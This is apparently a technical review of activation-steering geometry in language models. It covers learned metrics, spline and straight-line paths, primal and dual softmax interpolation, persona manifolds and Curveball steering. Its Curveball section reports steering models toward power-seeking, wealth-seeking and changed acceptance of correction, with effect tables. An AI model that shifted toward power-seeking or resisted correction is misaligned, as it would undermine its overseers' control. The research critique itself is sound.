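| Arrival: target is the most likely token | Line and spline | 29% | 100% | 42% | 100% |
| | Learned metric | 76% | 100% | 48% | 100% |
| Waypoints where the most likely token is any listed answer | Straight line | 4% | 13% | 79% | 41% |
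| | Spline | 5% | 18% | 81% | 48% |
| | Learned metric | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The learned metric's naturalness score is 12 times better than the stronger baseline's on weekdays and 2.4 times better on months, but worse than both baselines' on letters and ages. Arrival is stronger on every task, though only slightly on letters. The differences in naturalness are very consistent across pairs of answers, but each task's results come from a single trained encoder, so they don't show how much scores would vary between training runs.

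Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the method finds natural routes when there are few possible answers, but four tasks are too few to establish this. The two tasks with few answers are also the two that form loops, while letters and ages form open sequences. The looped tasks are also the ones where the baselines rarely made any listed answer the most likely token, so the twelvefold gain on weekdays may be due more to the baselines' poor performance than to the learned route.

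There is a more specific reason to expect a shortest-path method to score poorly on ages. Most pairs of ages are probably close to the maximum Hellinger distance apart, so the shortest path goes almost directly from one age to the other, and the naturalness score penalises such shortcuts. Consistent with this, the learned path made only 14% of the intermediate ages the most likely answer at some waypoint, compared with 95% for the spline. The learned path's outputs moved a total Hellinger length of 1.10, about the length of a direct fade between two certain and different answers, $(\pi/2)/\sqrt2 = 1.11$.

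On the same task, the spline's outputs traced a path of length 8.1. Oozeer and colleagues read this as overshooting, because two distributions can never be more than 1 apart. But two random ages between 10 and 100 are about 30 years apart on average, and a path that makes the model give dozens of answers in turn has to be long. They also say the learned metric loses to the baselines on the larger tasks because the baselines mostly fail to steer and so stay close to where they started. This doesn't fit ages, where both baselines ended with the target as the most likely token every time.

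On weekdays, the learned path passed through 63% of the intermediate answers and the spline through 37%, even though only the spline had been given their order. On months, the learned path passed through 50% and the spline through 82%.

### Encoders confined to 64 components

Oozeer and colleagues also trained encoders on 64 principal components of the activations instead of all 4,096 numbers. Some encoders learned from output distances, and others from diffusion distances between activations, which need neither labels nor a list of tokens. They varied the weight of the distance loss from 0.1 to 500, and included an ordinary autoencoder trained only to rebuild its input. In all, they tested 15 encoders on weekdays and seven on months.

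None of them improved steering. On weekdays, every score was within about 0.0001 of the straight line's. The target's final probability was always 4.9% because the paths all end at the same 64 components. Even the encoder that learned the distances best, with a correlation of 0.69 between its code distances and the training distances, produced paths that were as ineffective as the rest.

The encoders trained on diffusion distances recovered the shape of the concept. In their two-dimensional codes, the weekdays formed a closed loop for each wording of the questions, and so did the months, with the summer months closer together than the winter ones. So a network can learn the loop without labels, an order or any information about outputs, but using the loop to control the model is harder.

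These encoders may have had no effect because no path works when only 64 components are changed. This is plausible for weekdays, where the labelled spline did no better. On months, however, the spline scored 0.1152 and the straight line 0.1116, so a curved path could change the outputs. All seven encoders scored between 0.1116 and 0.1117 on months, apparently because their paths curved very little.

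Oozeer and colleagues attribute their main method's success to combining full activations with output distances. Output distances alone were not enough, since encoders trained on them also failed on weekdays. But moving from 64 components to the full activation changed both the encoder's input and how much of the activation the steering replaced.

### Why the spline lost its advantage

In the original study, the spline beat the straight line by a factor of almost three on every task, but in this re-run the two are nearly equal. The table compares ratios because Wurgaft and colleagues add up the distances at 50 waypoints, which may put the raw scores on different scales.

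| | Original study | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Weekday prompts | 49, in one wording | 1,029, in 21 wordings |
| Straight line replaces | The whole activation | 64 components |
| Spline replaces | 64 components | 64 components |
| Line's score divided by spline's: weekdays | 2.7 | 1.00 |
| Months | 3.0 | 0.97 |
| Letters | 2.9 | 1.13 |
| Ages | 2.6 | 0.91 |

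The number of wordings probably matters a lot for weekdays. The original 49 prompts differed only within the 64 components. With 1,029 prompts, much of the variation can lie outside those components, and steering leaves that part of the activation unchanged. Some of it may affect how the reply begins. An instruction-tuned model could easily start its answer with "The" or "To", and in the re-run a weekday was the most likely token at only 4% to 5% of the baselines' waypoints. For the original prompts and model, Gupta and colleagues found that the weekday names together have 74% of the next-token probability.

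If other words dominate the output, the naturalness score mostly measures their total probability and hardly depends on whether the path is near Tuesday or in the middle of the circle. This would explain the tie on weekdays, and perhaps the one on months. It can't explain the result on letters, where the spline led by only 13% even though about 80% of the baselines' waypoints gave a letter.

For letters and ages, the change to the straight line may matter more. The original line removed all prompt-specific information, so some of the spline's advantage may have come from keeping part of that information rather than from its shape. The advantage mostly disappears in the re-run, which treats the two paths equally, but the re-run also uses a different model and different prompts, so it isn't clear which change was responsible.

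### The missing straight line

The comparison between the learned metric and the baselines has a similar problem. The learned path replaces all 4,096 numbers, while the line and the spline replace 64 components. Oozeer and colleagues say openly that this is not a like-for-like comparison and that part of the stronger arrival comes from it. (One of their appendices instead says that all methods use the same partial replacement. That can't be right for the main results, because the endpoint scores would then be identical.)

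The unequal replacement accounts for the entire difference in arrival scores. Every path to Thursday ends at the Thursday centroid, whatever metric produced it, so a straight line that replaced the whole activation would have exactly the same arrival scores as the learned path. The higher probabilities at the end are therefore not evidence for the learned metric.

Naturalness depends on the whole path, so the metric could matter there. Let $x$ be the weekday score of a straight line that replaces the whole activation. The total gain then splits into two factors:

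$$\frac{0.1014}{0.0085} = \frac{0.1014}{x}\times\frac{x}{0.0085}.$$

The first factor is the gain from replacing more of the activation, and the second is the gain from the path. If $x$ were 0.02, for example, replacing more would improve the score by a factor of about 5, and the path would improve it by a further factor of about 2.4. Oozeer and colleagues didn't measure $x$, but they list this control among the most direct next steps.

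The evidence is mixed on whether the learned path differs from a straight line. In the original study, replacing the whole activation with points on a straight line sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day of the week near the line's midpoint. The learned path never did this in the re-run, which suggests that it isn't just a straight line, although the model and prompts were different. But the solver starts from the straight line, and with the 64-component encoders for months it seems to have produced almost straight paths.

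Measuring $x$ would need no training or solver. For weekdays, it would take 16,800 runs through only the last few layers of the model (21 pairs × 50 waypoints × 16 prompts). A spline in the full space would be almost as easy to test, and Gupta and colleagues already fit theirs in that space.

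## What kind of blend lies halfway between two concepts?

A path from Monday to Thursday can pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, but many pairs of concepts have no values in between. No series of other cities lies between predicting "Paris" and predicting "Berlin", so the halfway point has to be a blend of the two predictions. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) compare two of the possible ways to blend predictions at the last step of a network, where the softmax function turns the final activation into probabilities.

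### Two descriptions of one prediction

Let $\lambda$ be the final activation and $\gamma_y$ the output embedding of token $y$, the vector whose product with $\lambda$ gives the token's logit. Softmax gives the token the probability

$$P_\lambda(y) = \exp\!\big(\lambda^\top\gamma_y - A(\lambda)\big), \qquad A(\lambda)=\log\sum_{y'}\exp(\lambda^\top\gamma_{y'}).$$

The function $A$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Its gradient is the average output embedding under the current prediction:

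$$\nabla A(\lambda) = \sum_y P_\lambda(y)\,\gamma_y = \phi(\lambda).$$

Two activations with the same $\phi$ always give the same prediction, so $\phi$ describes a prediction as completely as $\lambda$ does. Park and colleagues call $\lambda$ the primal coordinates and $\phi$ the dual coordinates.

Both appear in the KL divergence between two predictions. The logarithm of the ratio $P_\lambda(y)/P_{\lambda'}(y)$ is $(\lambda-\lambda')^\top\gamma_y + A(\lambda') - A(\lambda)$. Averaging over tokens drawn from $P_\lambda$ replaces $\gamma_y$ with $\phi(\lambda)$, which gives

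$$\text{KL}(P_\lambda\,\|\,P_{\lambda'}) = A(\lambda') - A(\lambda) - \phi(\lambda)^\top(\lambda'-\lambda).$$

Since $\phi$ is the gradient of $A$, this is the height of $A$ at $\lambda'$ above the plane that touches $A$ at $\lambda$. A divergence that measures this height for a convex function is a Bregman divergence. If $A$ were $\tfrac12\|\lambda\|^2$, the height would be half the squared ordinary distance, and $\phi$ would equal $\lambda$. Softmax's $A$ is not of this form, so a line that is straight in one set of coordinates is usually curved in the other. There are therefore two natural ways to interpolate:

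$$\text{primal: } \lambda_t = (1-t)\lambda_0 + t\lambda_1, \qquad \text{dual: } \phi_t = (1-t)\,\phi(\lambda_0) + t\,\phi(\lambda_1).$$

If there are only two tokens, with the numbers 1 and 0 as their embeddings, $\lambda$ is the log-odds of the first token and $\phi$ is its probability. The primal midpoint between a 50% and a 99% probability of the first token is 91%, and the dual midpoint is 74.5%.

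Information geometry calls both paths geodesics because they are straight, though neither is the shortest path under a metric. What counts as straight depends on a connection, a rule for carrying a direction from one point to the next. A metric determines one connection, whose straight paths are also locally shortest. *Cramer-Rao Lower Bound and Information Geometry* (2013) explains that the statistician Shun-ichi Amari used two other connections instead. The primal path is straight under one and the dual path under the other.

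### Three midpoints between Paris and Berlin

Suppose one prompt makes a model give 80% to "Paris", 2% to "Berlin" and 18% to "the" (as in "the capital of France"), and another prompt swaps the two cities. The primal path averages the logits, which amounts to taking a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling it:

$$P_t(y) \propto P_0(y)^{1-t}\,P_1(y)^{t}.$$

Halfway, each city has a weight of $\sqrt{0.80\times 0.02} = 0.126$ before rescaling, and "the" still has 0.18. Dividing by the sum of the three values, 0.433, raises "the" to 42%. The dual path here averages the probabilities themselves and leaves "the" at 18%. The shortest path under the Fisher metric follows a great circle on the sphere of square-root probabilities, which is also used for the Hellinger distance. Its midpoint lies between the midpoints of the other two paths.

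| Midpoint | Paris | Berlin | the | Average KL(midpoint ‖ endpoint) | Average KL(endpoint ‖ midpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Great circle | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Dual | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.47 |

On that sphere, the great circle has length 1.12, the dual path 1.14 and the primal path 1.19. Although these lengths are close, one of the paths more than doubles the probability of "the" and another leaves it unchanged, so length is a poor guide to which blend a path will produce.

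### What both prompts allow and what either allows

The last two columns of the table illustrate a result that Park and colleagues prove for every softmax model. Among all the predictions that the model can express, the primal point at $t$ minimises

$$(1-t)\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + t\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,P_1),$$

and the dual point minimises the same sum with the arguments of each KL divergence reversed.

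The direction matters because $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is large when $Q$ gives little probability to something that is likely under $P$. A primal midpoint must therefore avoid outcomes that are unlikely under either endpoint, so it concentrates on those that are plausible under both. Park and colleagues compare it to the logical operator AND. A dual midpoint must cover everything that is likely under either endpoint, which makes it resemble OR. The comparison is loose, since the primal midpoint gives "the" more probability than either prompt does.

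Both patterns appeared in Gemma-3-4B, an open language model from Google. Near the middle of the primal path between a "Paris" prompt and a "Berlin" prompt, words that suited both, such as "the" and "called", became more likely, and the two city names became less likely. On the dual path, the probability of each city changed steadily. The patterns also appeared in MetaCLIP-2, which scores how well images match a caption, so its softmax is over a collection of images. Halfway along the primal path from "a black dog" to "a white dog", a picture of a black-and-white dog became much more likely than at either end. The dual midpoint split the probability between pictures of black dogs and pictures of white dogs.

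The primal formula matters for anyone who averages activations hoping that a model will keep two options open. *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (2026) considers the best case, in which a transformer carries an average of two states perfectly to its final layer. Even then, softmax produces the geometric blend, and the model's output token becomes part of its next input, so the distortion affects every later step.

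### When the mixture is out of reach

The dual path is exactly a linear mixture of the two predictions, as Park and colleagues describe it, only if the model can express that mixture. The mixture's average output embedding is always $\phi_t$, so if some activation produces the mixture, that activation is the dual point. Otherwise, the dual point gives a different prediction with the same average embedding. *q-Paths* (2021) states the general rule that the mixture minimises the second KL sum over all distributions, while the point with averaged coordinates minimises it only within the model's family. The paper credits this rule in part to earlier work by Grosse and colleagues.

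In the Paris example, three embeddings that don't lie on one line can express any set of three positive probabilities, so the dual path is the mixture. Gemma-3-4B has 262,000 tokens but only a few thousand dimensions, so it cannot express most distributions over its vocabulary. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) named this limitation the softmax bottleneck.

Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, give an example. If the embeddings of four words form a parallelogram, so that king + woman = queen + man, then the same equation holds for their logits, whatever the activation. It follows that

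$$P(\text{king})\,P(\text{woman}) = P(\text{queen})\,P(\text{man}).$$

If the embeddings of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form an exact parallelogram, no activation can give "king" and "woman" half the probability each. If these are the only four words, the dual midpoint between 100% "king" and 100% "woman" gives 25% to each of the four. Real embeddings form only approximate parallelograms, so a model could in principle rank "king" and "woman" first and second. But Chang and McCallum found that GPT-2 often fails to do so when both words fit the context.

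The difference is even clearer for ages. Suppose the output embedding of age $k$ is $(k, k^2)$. The logits are then quadratic in $k$, so any prediction concentrated around one age must be a bell curve. Suppose one prediction is centred on 20 and another on 40, both with a standard deviation of 2.

- The primal midpoint is a bell curve centred on 30 with the same standard deviation.
- The true mixture has two peaks, at 20 and 40, and almost no probability at 30.
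- The dual midpoint has to match the mixture's mean and spread with a single bell curve, so it is centred on 30 with a standard deviation of about 10.

The arrangement of the embeddings here makes the straight line in activation space pass through the intermediate ages in order, as a curved path did in the steering experiments. When three embeddings are in general position, as with Paris and Berlin, a straight line produces "the" instead.

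### Steering with a probe

Often a researcher has no second activation to interpolate towards, only a linear probe for a concept such as male versus female. The probe is a vector $\beta$ such that the model's probability of the female version rises with $\beta^\top\lambda$. The usual method, which Park and colleagues call Euclidean steering, adds a multiple of the probe to the activation:

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_0 + t\beta.$$

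One objection to Euclidean steering, which adds a probe to an activation, is that the two are different kinds of object. An activation is a position, while a probe is a set of weights that turns a position into a score. If we stretch one coordinate of the activations by a factor of 10, the probe's weight on it has to shrink by a factor of 10 to give the same score. Adding the new probe to the new activation then moves that coordinate only a hundredth as far in the original units, so the effect of steering depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

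Output embeddings are also weights that turn an activation into a score, so they rescale just as the probe does. The dual coordinate $\phi$ is an average of output embeddings. Park and colleagues therefore add the probe there, which they call dual steering:

$$\phi(\lambda_t) = \phi(\lambda_0) + t\beta.$$

Suppose a model completes "He is my" with the same three probabilities as in the Paris example: 80% for "father", 2% for "mother" and 18% for "friend". Suppose also that "friend" scores halfway between the other two on the probe $\gamma_{\text{mother}} - \gamma_{\text{father}}$. By the time Euclidean steering makes "mother" as likely as "father", it has raised "friend" to 42%. Dual steering moves probability from "father" to "mother" and leaves "friend" at 18%.

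Park and colleagues prove that this holds beyond the example. Suppose we want the activation with probe score $\beta^\top\lambda = c$ that changes the prediction least, as measured by $\text{KL}(P_{\lambda_0}\,\|\,P_\lambda)$. The gradient of this divergence with respect to $\lambda$ is $\phi(\lambda)-\phi(\lambda_0)$. At a minimum with $\beta^\top\lambda$ fixed, the gradient must be a multiple of $\beta$, which is the rule for dual steering. Minimising Euclidean distance under the same constraint gives Euclidean steering.

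This first part of the theorem limits the total change in the prediction. The second part concerns unrelated changes only, and it needs two further assumptions. The probe score must determine the probability of the concept exactly, for every activation with that score. The concept must also separate cleanly from the rest of the prediction, so that the odds of "mother" against "father" are the same as those of "aunt" against "uncle". The divergence then splits into two terms:

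$$m\cdot\text{KL}(\text{concept before}\,\|\,\text{concept after}) + \text{KL}(\text{rest before}\,\|\,\text{rest after}),$$

where $m$ is the total probability of all such word pairs before steering. Fixing the probe score fixes the first term, so the smallest total change is also the smallest unrelated change. If we reverse the direction of the divergence, $m$ becomes the total probability of the pairs after steering. The total can then shrink when probability moves from the word pairs to unrelated words, which is how "friend" gains.

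### Taking the steps

The dual coordinates can't move freely. Because $\phi$ is an average of output embeddings, it has to stay among them, and a large enough multiple of $\beta$ would take it outside. Park and colleagues therefore follow the dual path in small steps of the activation, each of which solves

$$\big(\text{Cov}[\gamma\mid\lambda] + \alpha I\big)\,\Delta\lambda = \varepsilon\beta.$$

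The Fisher metric at the final layer is the covariance of the output embeddings under the current prediction. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that the squared length of a step under this metric is the variance of the changes the step makes to the logits.

The term $\alpha I$ lets the method work when predictions are too confident. If a model assigns probability only to "father" and "uncle", the covariance contains no direction that leads from "father" to "mother", and the equation has no solution without $\alpha I$. Adding the term makes the first steps spread probability over more words until that direction appears. A very large $\alpha$ would reduce the method to Euclidean steering, because the covariance would no longer matter. Park and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.005$ and only the 20,000 most likely tokens at each step.

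### Results on text and images

The experiments on Gemma-3-4B used a list of over 300 word pairs to test three changes of verb form and a change from English to French. The prompts were passages of ordinary web text for which the model's top three tokens all belonged to the relevant side of the list and together had at least 70% of the probability. The experiments on MetaCLIP-2 used everyday photographs and pictures of coloured shapes. Both sets of experiments compared the two steering methods at equal probabilities of the target concept and measured three side effects: the total probability of the word or image pairs, the KL divergence of the rest of the prediction, and changes in its ranking.

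Dual steering generally had smaller side effects on all three measures. In one example, the text ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the goal was to turn verbs into their third-person form. Euclidean steering gave much of the probability to "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". In another example, Euclidean steering of "a photo of one cat" towards dogs made a picture of a cat and a dog together the top result at intermediate steps, which resembles the AND-like blend of the primal path.

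The size of dual steering's advantage depended on the probe. Park and colleagues averaged differences between activations to get one probe and differences between dual coordinates to get another. With the first probe, Euclidean steering also changed the rest of the prediction only slightly for several concepts, although it could still reorder the unrelated outputs. Dual steering's lead on the KL measure is partly expected, because the method minimises a closely related quantity.

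The probes did not fully meet the theorem's assumption. At the same probe score, activations produced by dual steering usually had a lower probability of the target concept than natural activations did. This is likely a side effect of the method, which raises the probe score in the way that changes the prediction least. If the probe responds to anything that doesn't affect the output, dual steering will raise the score by changing that. Park and colleagues continued each path until the concept reached a probability of 99.99%, which corrects for the weaker effect but makes the path longer.

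### "Between" depends on the geometry

In the MetaCLIP-2 example, the straight path from "cat" to "dog" produces a picture of both animals along the way, but the other path does not, even though both start at the same caption and use the same probe. The picture is evidence of how the model responds to a straight line in its activations. It does not show that the model places "cat and dog" between "cat" and "dog" regardless of the path. Any explanation of a concept change based on a path depends on the geometry that defines the path.

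This differs from the problem Picozzi raises, which is that distances between activations change under an invertible linear change of coordinates. Such a change keeps straight lines straight in both $\lambda$ and $\phi$, so it leaves both interpolation paths unchanged. Choosing between the paths means choosing between two kinds of blend, and a better coordinate system won't settle that choice. The primal path suits someone looking for outputs that fit both prompts, while the dual path suits someone who wants a model to remain undecided. An intermediate output that appears on the primal, dual and shortest paths is less likely to be a product of the chosen geometry.

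### Before the final layer

The theory applies directly only where softmax acts on the activation. Most steering happens many layers earlier, and the layers in between are nonlinear. As a function of an earlier activation, the KL divergence is generally not a Bregman divergence, so there are no matching dual coordinates in which to draw a straight line.

Wang and colleagues can still take individual steps at an earlier layer by pulling both the covariance and the probe back through the intervening layers and solving the same kind of equation there. Each step approximately minimises the change in output for a given change in the concept, but the whole path need not do so. For verb forms, five other steering methods caused between 1.4 and 6.5 times as much unrelated change as this method in GPT-2 Small, and between 1.8 and 3.6 times as much at the early and middle layers of two larger models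 (all medians). Picozzi also found that recomputing the direction after every step kept the accumulated change in output between 11 and 127 times smaller than following the plain gradient to the same goal. As with Wang and colleagues' metric, the advantage shrank towards the output, which is the only place where the theory of dual paths holds exactly.

Confident predictions may also be a greater obstacle at intermediate layers. Kerce (2026), in *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers*, measured the softmax covariance at these layers in small transformers and found an effective rank of 8 in 516 dimensions. A probe will usually point partly outside these few directions, and the regularising term then determines much of the step. Dividing the residual stream into separate streams raised the effective rank by up to 22. Kerce also found that steering at a layer worked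 better when the primal and dual directions for a concept were more similar, with a threshold at a cosine similarity of about 0.3.

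## When is a straight line good enough?

A straight path needs no metric, solver or training, so it is the sensible choice wherever a curved path would give similar results. Such cases are more common than one would expect from the weekday circle.

### Low curvature in early autoencoders

*The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* compares the straight line between two latent codes with the geodesic under the decoder's pullback metric. On an artificial saddle-shaped surface, the geodesic was about 35% shorter. In variational autoencoders with 32 latent dimensions, trained on real pictures of celebrity faces and house numbers, the two paths had similar lengths and looked alike.

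They also checked whether geodesic distance groups similar pictures better than straight-line distance does. Their score is 1 minus the share of all squared distance that lies within groups, so higher is better. Geodesic distance raised the score from 0.764 to 0.778 for faces grouped by hair colour and by open or closed mouth, and from 0.9021 to 0.9025 for house numbers grouped by digit.

Later results on similar models are mostly consistent with this. Syrota and colleagues found that faces along straight lines looked almost the same as faces along geodesics, and Yu and colleagues found that distances added up along straight lines rank pairs of pictures almost exactly as geodesic distances do. But the 2017 study used the plain metric $J^\top J$, which ignores the decoder's uncertainty, so its geodesics may have crossed gaps in the data that geodesics under a better metric would go around.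 The 2017 researchers also warned that they had tried only one architecture and two datasets.

The result also doesn't carry over to steering a language model. A Swiss roll is intrinsically flat, since it unrolls without distortion, and an autoencoder supplies coordinates on its surface, so a straight line between codes stays on the surface. Steering along a straight line between activations means moving through the surrounding activation space, where the line can leave the surface whether or not the surface is intrinsically flat.

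### The distance-ratio test

A common way to look for this problem is to divide the length of the geodesic between two points by the straight-line distance between them:

$$R = \frac{d_{\text{geodesic}}}{d_{\text{straight}}}.$$

If both lengths use ordinary distance and the geodesic has to stay on the manifold, $R$ is never below 1. It equals 1 only if the straight line stays on the manifold too.

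The ratio responds weakly to a detour. For a shallow arc that rises to a height $h$ above a straight line of length $c$,

$$R \approx 1 + \tfrac{8}{3}\,(h/c)^2.$$

A straight line can miss a curved path by a sizeable distance even when the ratio of the path's length to the line's is close to 1. On a circular arc, the midpoint of the line misses the arc by 14% of the line's length at a ratio of 1.05, and by 28% at a ratio of 1.2.

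Noise increases the ratio of path length to the straight-line distance between the endpoints, because it makes the path through the points zigzag. If eleven centroids lie on a straight line, one unit apart, and each has an estimation error of length 0.5 in a random direction of a high-dimensional space, the ratio is about $\sqrt{1 + 0.25 + 0.25} = 1.22$ even though the true path has no curvature. A measured ratio should therefore be compared with the ratio for points scattered by the same amount around a straight line.

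### Two thousand personas

*PersonaManifold* (September 2026) applies the ratio to the personalities that a language model can adopt. The researchers gave about 2,000 persona descriptions, including 500 of literary characters, to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 questions about everyday situations under each persona. The persona's vector is the average activation at the end of the answers, minus the average for the same model with no persona. The vectors vary in roughly 15 to 23 independent ways, many more than the five traits of the standard personality questionnaire.

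The metric comes from each persona's nearest neighbours, about 110 of them in Llama. Let $v_a$ be the directions in which the neighbours of persona $x_i$ vary most, and $\lambda_a$ the variance in each. Then

$$G(x_i) = \sum_a \frac{1}{\lambda_a + \epsilon}\; v_a v_a^\top.$$

Each persona has its own metric, which gives a step a shorter length if similar personas often differ in that direction than if they rarely do. The distance between two personas is the length of the shortest path between them through a graph of neighbours. The length of each link in the graph is the average of its lengths under the metrics at its two ends.

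If we average the squared length of the links from one persona under that persona's own metric, the variances cancel and the result is roughly the number of directions in the sum, whether the neighbours are close or far away. The distance is therefore roughly a count of links. Under this metric, a unit of ordinary distance is shorter where personas are sparse, which is the reverse of a density metric. The graph, not the metric, keeps the paths near observed personas.

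To test the distance, the researchers asked 150 further questions about behaviour and built 10,000 triplets from the answers. Each triplet contains one persona, another from the 5% that behaved most like it, and a third from the 20% that behaved least like it. A distance measure passes if it places the second persona closer to the first than the third, which random guessing would do half the time.

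| Distance | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Straight line, rescaled by the overall covariance | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Graph path with ordinary lengths | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Graph path with the local covariance metric | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

About a third of Llama's gain comes from rescaling alone, which needs no curved path. Even the best distance measure fails on nearly a third of the triplets, although the two personas being compared behave very differently.

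The gain grew with the ratio. In Llama it was 1.4 points for the quarter of pairs with the lowest ratio and 11.7 points for the quarter with the highest, where accuracy rose from 58.9% to 70.6%. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because two distances that are nearly proportional rank pairs in nearly the same order. But that doesn't explain why the geodesic distance was right more often when the two disagreed. This is the best evidence in the study that the geometry is related to behaviour.

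The study recommends geodesic steering when the ratio of geodesic length to straight-line distance is above 1.2, as it is for about 60% of random pairs. This threshold is hard to interpret because the geodesic length is measured in local standard deviations and the straight-line distance in activation units, and the paper gives no way to convert between them. A ratio of 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean the space is flat, and a high ratio could mean only that two personas differ in an unusual direction. Computing the ratio for a flat cloud of 2,000 points with the same covariance would be a useful control.

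### What happens between two personas

For steering, the researchers smoothed the graph path with a spline, took ten waypoints and generated at least 20 turns of dialogue at each. They compared this with a straight line and with spherical interpolation, which follows a great circle and so doesn't shrink the vector midway as a straight line does. The table gives the Llama results for 50 pairs with high ratios and 50 with low ones.

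| Measure | High ratio: straight | Spherical | Geodesic | Low ratio: straight | Spherical | Geodesic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Smoothness | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Adherence to the manifold | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The choice of path hardly matters at low ratios, but at high ratios the geodesic does clearly better than the straight line. Spherical interpolation closes little of that gap, so shrinkage is probably not the main problem with the straight line.

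Coherence is the average similarity among the replies at one waypoint. On the straight line it fell from 0.72 at the ends to 0.43 in the middle, while on the geodesic it stayed at 0.66 or above. One path, with a ratio of 1.73, led from a conflict-averse pediatrician to a confrontational trial lawyer. When asked how it would respond to public criticism at work, the model at the midpoint of the straight line offered to "both appreciate and challenge the criticism". On the geodesic it proposed acknowledging the valid points and then presenting its evidence at a follow-up meeting. Human raters also found the geodesic dialogues more natural for high-ratio pairs, rating them 3.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.18 for the straight line.

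A coherent persona is not necessarily an intermediate one, however. A path that kept the pediatrician until the halfway mark and then switched to the lawyer would score 0.72 throughout. Adherence is no better as a test, since it uses the same geodesic distance that was used to construct the path. Smoothness, the share of steps on which a personality trait moves towards its target value, is the most relevant measure. The straight line scores 0.52, which is about what random steps would give. But the trait scores come from a personality questionnaire, and the same paper argues that a model's answers to such questionnaires are a poor guide to its behaviour.

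Without the spline, the graph path runs in straight segments from one real persona to the next. It scored 0.67 for coherence, so most of the improvement in coherence over the single straight line came from passing near real personas. It scored only 0.58 for smoothness, which the spline improved a lot.

### Curveball Steering

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, used the ratio to test the linear representation hypothesis. They trained an ensemble of variational autoencoders on a language model's activations and averaged the decoders' pullback metrics. For each of four behaviours, such as seeking power or accepting correction, they took 500 random pairs of activations and divided the geodesic length by the straight-line distance between the latent codes. Many ratios were far from 1, and their distribution differed between behaviours. They concluded that the activation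 spaces are not linear.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these ratios, because the geodesic length is in activation units and the straight distance is in code units. For example, the decoder $f(z_1, z_2) = (3z_1, z_2)$ is linear, so its geodesics are straight lines, yet the ratio is 3 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. Such unequal stretching is likely in practice, since training a variational autoencoder pushes every coordinate in use towards the same spread. Measuring the straight latent line with the decoder's metric too, as the 2017 study did, would remove the problem.

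Raval and colleagues' steering method uses kernel principal component analysis instead of this metric. The analysis describes each activation by features that include products of its coordinates. They keep 20 such features, move the activation in a straight line from one class's average towards the other's in feature space, and map the result back. They then add back the part of the original activation that the features did not capture.

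For example, suppose a one-dimensional activation $x$ has features $(x, x^2)$. Then $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ have features (0, 0) and (2, 4). Their midpoint is (1, 2), but no $x$ has these features, and the closest match is $x = 1.37$. The same step in feature space thus moves different activations by different amounts. When $x$ has many coordinates, the direction of the move changes as well.

The table gives each method's largest effect. For behaviours, this is the percentage-point rise in the probability of choosing the matching answer. For traits, it is the rise in a score out of 100 assigned by a language model.

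| | Llama-3.2-1B: Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B: linear | Phi-3.5-mini: Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
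| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball beat the straight line on seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. On the traits, it lost three of four comparisons in Llama, two of them by a wide margin, while in Phi it won two, tied one and lost one. The straight line barely changed behaviours in Phi, which is puzzling because it raised every trait in that model by at least 61 points. It may have needed a larger step for the behaviours. The experiments measure how far each method can push a behaviour but provide little information about the states along the way.

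Raval and colleagues propose using their method, Curveball, when activations that lie further from their opposite-class partner get larger steps. In Llama, the correlation between distance and step size was between 0.38 and 0.54 for the three behaviours on which Curveball did better than the straight line. It was −0.42 for accepting correction and between 0 and 0.14 for the traits, and the straight line did better on all of these except sadness. That is a good record for a simple check, but they noticed the pattern in one model after seeing the results, and the check requires fitting the curved method first.

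### Easy to read, hard to steer

Researchers often justify a straight path by showing that a linear probe predicts the concept well. An October 2026 study of models that control robots, *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, explains why this isn't enough. Consider a value $t$ whose representation is a helix:

$$\varphi(t) = (t,\ \cos t,\ \sin t).$$

A probe can read $t$ without error from the first coordinate. Suppose we now steer from $t = 0$ to $t = \pi$ by adding $\pi$ to that coordinate. The probe gives the intended value, but the activation is at $(\pi, 1, 0)$, two units away from the natural activation for $\pi$, which is $(\pi, -1, 0)$. A fixed vector $v$ can follow the representation everywhere only if

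$$\varphi(u+\delta) - \varphi(u) \approx \delta\, v$$

for every starting value $u$. On the helix, the step from 0 to $\pi$ is $(\pi, -2, 0)$ and the step from $\pi$ to $2\pi$ is $(\pi, 2, 0)$.

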